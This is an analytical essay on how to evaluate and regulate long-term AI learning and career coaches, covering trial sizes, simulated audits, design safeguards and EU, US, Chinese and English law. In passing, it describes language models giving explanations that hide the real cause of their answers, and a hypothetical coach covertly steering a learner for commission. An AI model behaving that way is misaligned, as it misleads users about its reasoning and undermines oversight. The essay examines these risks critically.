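Randomised delayed access gives researchers a comparison group. They draw lots to decide who gets the coach now and who gets it in two years, which is easier to defend than refusing it to half of the participants for good. But the clean comparison ends when the second group gets the coach, so measuring effects over ten years would mean making that group wait ten years. Few people would wait that long without using a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and the trial would then compare the coach with that assistant instead of with no AI. The provider will also have replaced the coach's underlying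 model several times by the end.

Changes in learners' goals should be measured separately. Once a year, learners could write down what they want from work and study, without the coach's help and where it can't read their answers. Researchers who don't know which learners have a coach would classify these statements and those of similar people without one, so that the two groups could be compared. Suppose the share who want to work in computing rises from 20 to 35 per cent among coached learners and from 20 to 30 per cent among the others. The coach might account for five of the fifteen percentage points, but people who choose to have a coach may already be more restless or ambitious, and matching the groups on age, grades and income doesn't remove that difference. Writing down a goal every year may also make people stick to it.

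Auditors can use simulated learners instead of waiting years to see how real ones fare. They would create two versions of Elin who differ only in their parents' income, run both through ten simulated years with the coach, and compare the colleges it suggests. *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions* (2026) describes a similar framework, TSJ, which tests companion products over many simulated weeks and accounts for the user's stage of development. Most tests are narrower. *LifeSide* (2026) points out that tests of an agent's memory mainly check whether it recalls facts, while tests of emotional support use short, self-contained conversations.

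Two runs with the same Elin will also diverge, because the coach's replies vary and early suggestions affect later ones. Auditors therefore need identical pairs for comparison. If identical pairs end up in different fields 30 per cent of the time and pairs with different incomes do so 40 per cent of the time, only the extra ten percentage points can be due to income.

Before a coach is released, simulated audits can show what it offers different people, but not how much a real teenager would change in response, because a script or another language model determines how a simulated Elin changes her mind.

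### The size of one trial

Suppose researchers suspect that a coach draws people into computing. Without it, 20 per cent of learners choose the field, and they want to be able to detect a rise to 23 per cent. They want an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise if it is real (80 per cent power) and accept a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm if it isn't. The number of people needed in each arm of the trial is:

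n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the bell curve and correspond to the 5 per cent significance level and 80 per cent power. With p₁ = 0.20 and p₂ = 0.23, n is about 2,940. If 40 per cent drop out, the researchers have to recruit 2,940 / 0.6, or 4,900 per arm. That is 9,800 people in all, compared with the 517 who started the Leon trial.

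That is the favourable case, because it assumes that everyone offered the coach uses it and that the researchers know which field to watch.

| Situation | Needed at the end, per arm | Recruited per arm, with 40% dropping out |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the coach; one field | 2,940 | 4,900 |
| Everyone uses it; 20 fields tested | 5,600 | 9,300 |
| Half use it; one field | 11,500 | 19,100 |
| 15% use it; one field | 125,000 | 208,000 |

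The second row uses a stricter threshold for each field because a researcher who tests 20 fields at the 5 per cent level should expect about one false alarm. In the last two rows, the coach raises the share by three percentage points among those who use it and has no effect on the rest. Fifteen per cent is roughly the share of students with access to Khanmigo who engage with it.

Recruiting more people makes up for the number who leave, but it doesn't correct the bias that arises if those who leave differ from those who stay. Suppose the coach has no effect, and 20 per cent of each arm choose computing. In the coach's arm, 69 per cent of those who chose computing answer the last survey, perhaps because they are pleased with how things went, but only about 58 per cent of the others do. The survey will then show 23 per cent of the coach's arm in computing, which is the effect the researchers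 were looking for. They could reduce this risk by asking people at the start for permission to look up their enrolment and employment in official records.

Even a perfect trial of this design would miss influence that cancels out. If the coach talks 3 per cent of learners into computing and a different 3 per cent out of it, the share who choose it stays at 20 per cent.

### What developers and researchers measure now

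Oreopoulos and Low's trial, which lasted two school years, appears to be the longest randomised trial of a language-model tutor reported so far. It measured maths scores but not what students wanted. Cognitive Tutor, an older kind of AI tutor, had a trial of similar length in 147 American schools. In 2014 John Pane and colleagues reported that the software and its algebra course had no detectable effect in the first year but raised high-school scores by about 0.20 standard deviations in the second. Each student took the course for only one year, so the improvement, which a one-year trial would have missed, probably came from schools learning to use it.

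Developers test over much shorter periods. Khan Academy defines next-item correctness as whether a student gets the next problem on the same skill right, in the same session and without help from Khanmigo. Between October 2025 and April 2026 it used this and other measures in about 20 tests covering more than 15 million tutoring threads. Giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent right and wrong answers raised next-item correctness by 3.4 per cent, and pointing out prerequisites that the student hadn't mastered raised it by 2.7 per cent. The LearnLM trial could not show whether a pupil's history helps a tutor, but these tests suggest that it does, at least on the next problem.

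A student can still pass this test by copying a method she saw two minutes earlier. DiCerbo places the test at the fine-grained end of a range of signals in Khan Academy's *Kristen’s Corner Winter 2026* (2026). Repeating the question a week later, as Oreopoulos and Low did in one class, would cost little for an organisation that already logs every answer.

In May 2026, Hassan Khosravi and other education researchers proposed a framework for "AI learning companions", designed to put lasting learning ahead of performance on the current task. Its pedagogical part requires the companion to make students produce and recall things themselves, with support when they struggle, and to compare what they think they know with what they can do. Its adaptive part is a cycle in which the companion collects data about the learner, builds a model from that data, adapts its teaching, and evaluates the results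 to improve itself. A third part covers security, transparency, accountability and inclusion.

Khosravi and colleagues illustrated the framework with five existing tools. According to Hardman, only one of them, the University of Queensland's RiPPLE, builds a lasting model of each learner. Students use RiPPLE to write practice questions, review one another's and then practise with them, with help from AI companions at each stage. *From Dialogue to Task* (2026), a study of those companions, examined the quality of students' finished work and how well they did when practising immediately afterwards, but neither measures lasting learning.

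Downes (2026) thinks the framework may draw too sharp a line between AI for work and AI for learning. The experience of the customer-service workers supports his view, since they learned from a tool built for work, and Marit at 41 would do most of her learning on the job. The framework also leaves open the harder question of whose interests a career coach's advice serves. Elin's coach could steer her into accountancy to earn a commission and then teach her the subject very well, in a way that lasts.

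### Design rules and their costs

Expiry dates on inferred traits would stop a remark made at 19 from limiting the jobs Marit sees at 41. The right period depends on how fast people change. If one person in ten changes their mind about night work each year, and nobody changes back, a note of their original preference will be wrong for 19 per cent of people after two years and for 41 per cent after five. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* lists systems that let the strength of a memory decay or that store feedback with the context in which it holds. Neither method involves checking with the person whether the note is still true. If the coach asks, a learner who gets tired of the question may click "yes" each time. The evidence for expiry dates is indirect, because researchers have shown that out-of-date notes cause bad recommendations but haven't tested expiry dates on real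 learners.

A coach that shows which options it rejected, and why, lets people see how it is narrowing their choices. Under a list of five courses, Marit might read: "Left out 14 courses in other cities, because of a note from March, when you were 19." She can correct that in a few seconds. The reason has to come from a log of what the software did, because a language model asked to explain its choice may give a plausible reason that isn't the real one. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues added misleading cues to test questions and found that models changed their answers to fit the cues but almost never mentioned them in their explanations. Long lists of rejected options also take effort to read, and a provider could hide an awkward omission among 300 harmless ones. Even a full list would leave out any option the coach never considered.

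Planned periods without the coach would give Marit practice at working and deciding alone, and would provide the measurements described earlier. *Agentic AI and Pedagogical Best Practice* (2026) argues for deliberate friction and for fading support as students become competent, but it bases this on earlier research on teaching, not on a trial of scheduled breaks. A break could do harm at a bad time, such as the month when the plant closes, so Marit should be able to postpone it. She could also use another chatbot during the break. Some designers go further and plan for the coach to become unnecessary. *Design Principles and Observable Indicators for AI-Enabled Pedagogical Accompaniment* (2026) treats AI as a temporary aid that should keep directing learners towards people. UT Austin reports a suggestion that companion apps could have a planned ending, in which the AI "matures" and leaves,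 though subscription businesses have a financial reason to avoid this.

Having a person review major decisions would interrupt a coach that keeps repeating the same mistake at every stage of someone's schooling. *Instructional Governance by Design* (2026) recommends building approval gates into the software's workflow instead of leaving oversight to a separate policy. These reviews take time. A counsellor with 350 pupils who spent half an hour on each would need 175 hours, or five full working weeks, for a single round.

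Evidence suggests that reviewers often miss mistakes. In 2022 the legal scholar Ben Green examined 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms, and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight required. A reviewer who sees only the coach's summary will tend to agree with it. The review would probably work better if the counsellor talked to Elin and formed a view before looking at the coach's recommendation. An adult should be free to refuse the review.

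Separating advice from sales removes a coach's reason to steer Elin for a commission. No formal test prevents such steering, since even unambiguous desirability would let a coach choose between two acceptable careers based on commission. The best evidence comes from financial advice. In 2012 Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar reported on trained auditors who had posed as clients of American financial advisers. Many advisers recommended funds with higher fees, even when the auditor presented a sensible low-cost portfolio.

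Telling the customer about the commission isn't enough. In a 2005 experiment by Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, advisers who had to disclose a conflict of interest gave more biased advice, and the people they advised didn't discount it enough. Britain banned commission on new investment advice from the end of 2012. A review for the regulator found that advice was less biased towards particular products after the ban, but a government review in 2016 concluded that it was often too expensive for people with small sums to invest. A coach without commissions might likewise cost more than Elin's family can pay, unless a public body covers the difference. The provider would also have to keep sales results out of the coach's training data.

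### The EU: manipulation, emotions and high-risk uses

Few of these design rules are legal requirements. To see what the law covers, suppose Marit pays for her coach herself and uses it on her phone, with no school or employer involved.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 bans some practices wherever they happen, including at home. Article 5(1)(a) has applied since February 2025. It forbids AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques if four things are true:

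- The technique aims at materially distorting someone's behaviour, or has that effect.
- It does so by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision.
- The person takes a decision that she would not otherwise have taken.
- This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) adds a similar ban on exploiting people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation.

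Hiding music colleges from Elin to earn a commission looks deceptive enough, but she would find it hard to win a case. She would have to show significant harm, and she is happy as an accountant. She would also have to show what she would have decided without the coach, which nobody can observe. A coach that gave her a true reason every week to choose accountancy, but never a reason to choose music, might not count as deceptive.

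Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act forbids systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Stevens & Bolton, a law firm, notes that under the European Commission's guidelines the ban covers only inferences from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. It does not cover a coach that infers from Marit's typed messages that she is frightened about money, or one that listens to her voice in her own kitchen, outside work or education. The guidelines discuss a similar case, a language-learning app that recognises emotions, which they treat as lawful when people choose to use it themselves and banned when a school requires it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a practice outside the Act's bans may still break data protection law.

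The Act's most detailed duties apply to providers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. High-risk uses in education include deciding on admissions, judging what level of education a person should receive, and evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer the learning of people in educational institutions. These duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July and postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply to stand-alone systems in fields such as education and employment from 2 December 2027. Systems already on the market by then can stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly.

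Marit's private coach evaluates and steers her learning, but she isn't in an institution, so on the most natural reading it is not a high-risk system. Its classification is less clear when she uses it at 19 for her college course. The Commission published draft guidelines on classification at about the same time as the Omnibus, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*. The employment category covers recruiting and assessing candidates, so it would include a provider that ranked Marit for an employer in return for a placement fee, but probably not one that only advised her which jobs to apply for.

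Providers of home coaches clearly have one other duty, which is to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI. This protects Marit very little after the first day. The Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the Omnibus did not postpone this duty.

### Access, moving and erasure

Data protection law covers a consumer coach better, because it applies to personal data whether or not a school is involved. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British version, Marit can get a copy of her data, have errors corrected, move some of it to another service, and in many circumstances have it erased.

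Marit has a broad right to see the record. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that a candidate's exam answers and the examiner's comments on them are the candidate's personal data, so the coach's estimates and notes about her very probably count too. Her right to move the record to another provider is narrower, because it covers data she provided, which regulators take to include a log of her activity, but not what the provider inferred from that data. She could take 29 years of exercise answers to a rival coach, but might not be able to take the mastery estimates or the label "home-oriented". Losing the label would do her no harm, but the new coach would have to estimate her mastery again.

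The GDPR also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. This restriction would normally not apply to a coach that shapes Marit's career, because she makes the decision herself after reading its advice. It might apply if a college relied heavily on the coach's score to reject her.

### The United States

American federal law protects Marit according to her age and who holds the record. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) covers online services that are directed at children under 13 or whose operators know that a user is under 13. Operators need a parent's verifiable consent to collect a child's data, and the parent can see the data and have it deleted. Revised rules, which companies had to follow by April 2026, also forbid keeping children's data indefinitely. A coaching company that planned to store what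 Marit did at 12 until she was 41 would struggle to justify it. The Act does not cover what she tells the coach after her 13th birthday.

The Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA) gives parents, and later the students themselves, rights over education records held by schools that receive federal money or by companies acting for those schools. A coach that Marit's parents buy for home use holds no such records, so FERPA gives the family no rights over the coach's data about her, even though that data could be far more extensive than her school's.

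Adults' protection depends mainly on general consumer law and the state they live in. California's privacy law lets people see and delete data held by larger companies, and the state's attorney general has said that the right to see data covers inferences about them. UT Austin reports that in 2025 New York and California also passed laws on emotionally responsive companion chatbots. California's chatbot law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, which a warm coach might do, but it exempts tools used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. Both chatbot laws deal mainly with suicide risk and with reminding people they are talking to a machine. New York requires a reminder at least every three hours of continuous use, so if Marit used her coach for 29 years in 20-minute sessions, she would never reach the point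 where the law requires a second reminder.

### China's rules on human-like services

China's Interim Measures for human-like AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Five government bodies issued them, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services*. Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026) discusses the measures in connection with risks such as emotional dependence. Digital Policy Alert's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Humanized Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence* notes that Article 19 requires providers to offer a convenient way to exit.

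These rules apply whether or not a school is involved, so they could cover a home coach, depending on how it behaves. Tech Jack Solutions reports that the final version excludes productivity tools and covers only services that provide sustained emotional interaction. A coach that drills fractions would then be exempt, while one that consoles Marit every evening after the plant closes might not be. A coach that makes all her decisions but never comforts her would probably be exempt too, although she might depend on it more. A button that ends the conversation also does little for someone who can leave any evening but no longer trusts her own judgement.

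### England's standards for schools

The most specific rules come from England. The Department for Education's *Generative AI* (2026) sets out safety standards, updated in January 2026, for AI products used in schools and colleges. A product should start with hints and give a full solution only after a genuine attempt. It should report to teachers how often each pupil asks it to do the thinking for them. It should avoid flattery, guilt and other forms of pressure, and it should not prolong use to raise revenue, mix help with advertising, or use biased wording to steer pupils towards paid options. It should have time limits that pupils can't bypass, and it should keep what pupils type only when this supports learning or is needed for monitoring.

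The standards say that products should not give complete worked examples by default, but such examples usually suit novices, according to the evidence on teaching. The standards would also make career coaching difficult, because products should not draw pupils into personal or emotionally sensitive topics. A coach can hardly help Elin choose between music and accountancy without asking what she cares about.

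The standards are guidance for suppliers to schools and colleges, though they refer to laws that apply more widely. If Marit's parents buy the coach for use at home, the standards' rules on hints, flattery and paid options do not apply, but the Information Commissioner's children's code still limits how online services use her data until she is 18. At 41, only general data protection and consumer law protect her.

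The Department for Education also expects developers to publish a child-development impact plan with hypotheses, outcome measures and review intervals, and to have experts monitor how the product affects learners' development. Of the rules described here, this comes closest to requiring evidence about what years of coaching do to a person. But the plan doesn't have to include the pupil's goals, and the expectation ends when she leaves school or college.
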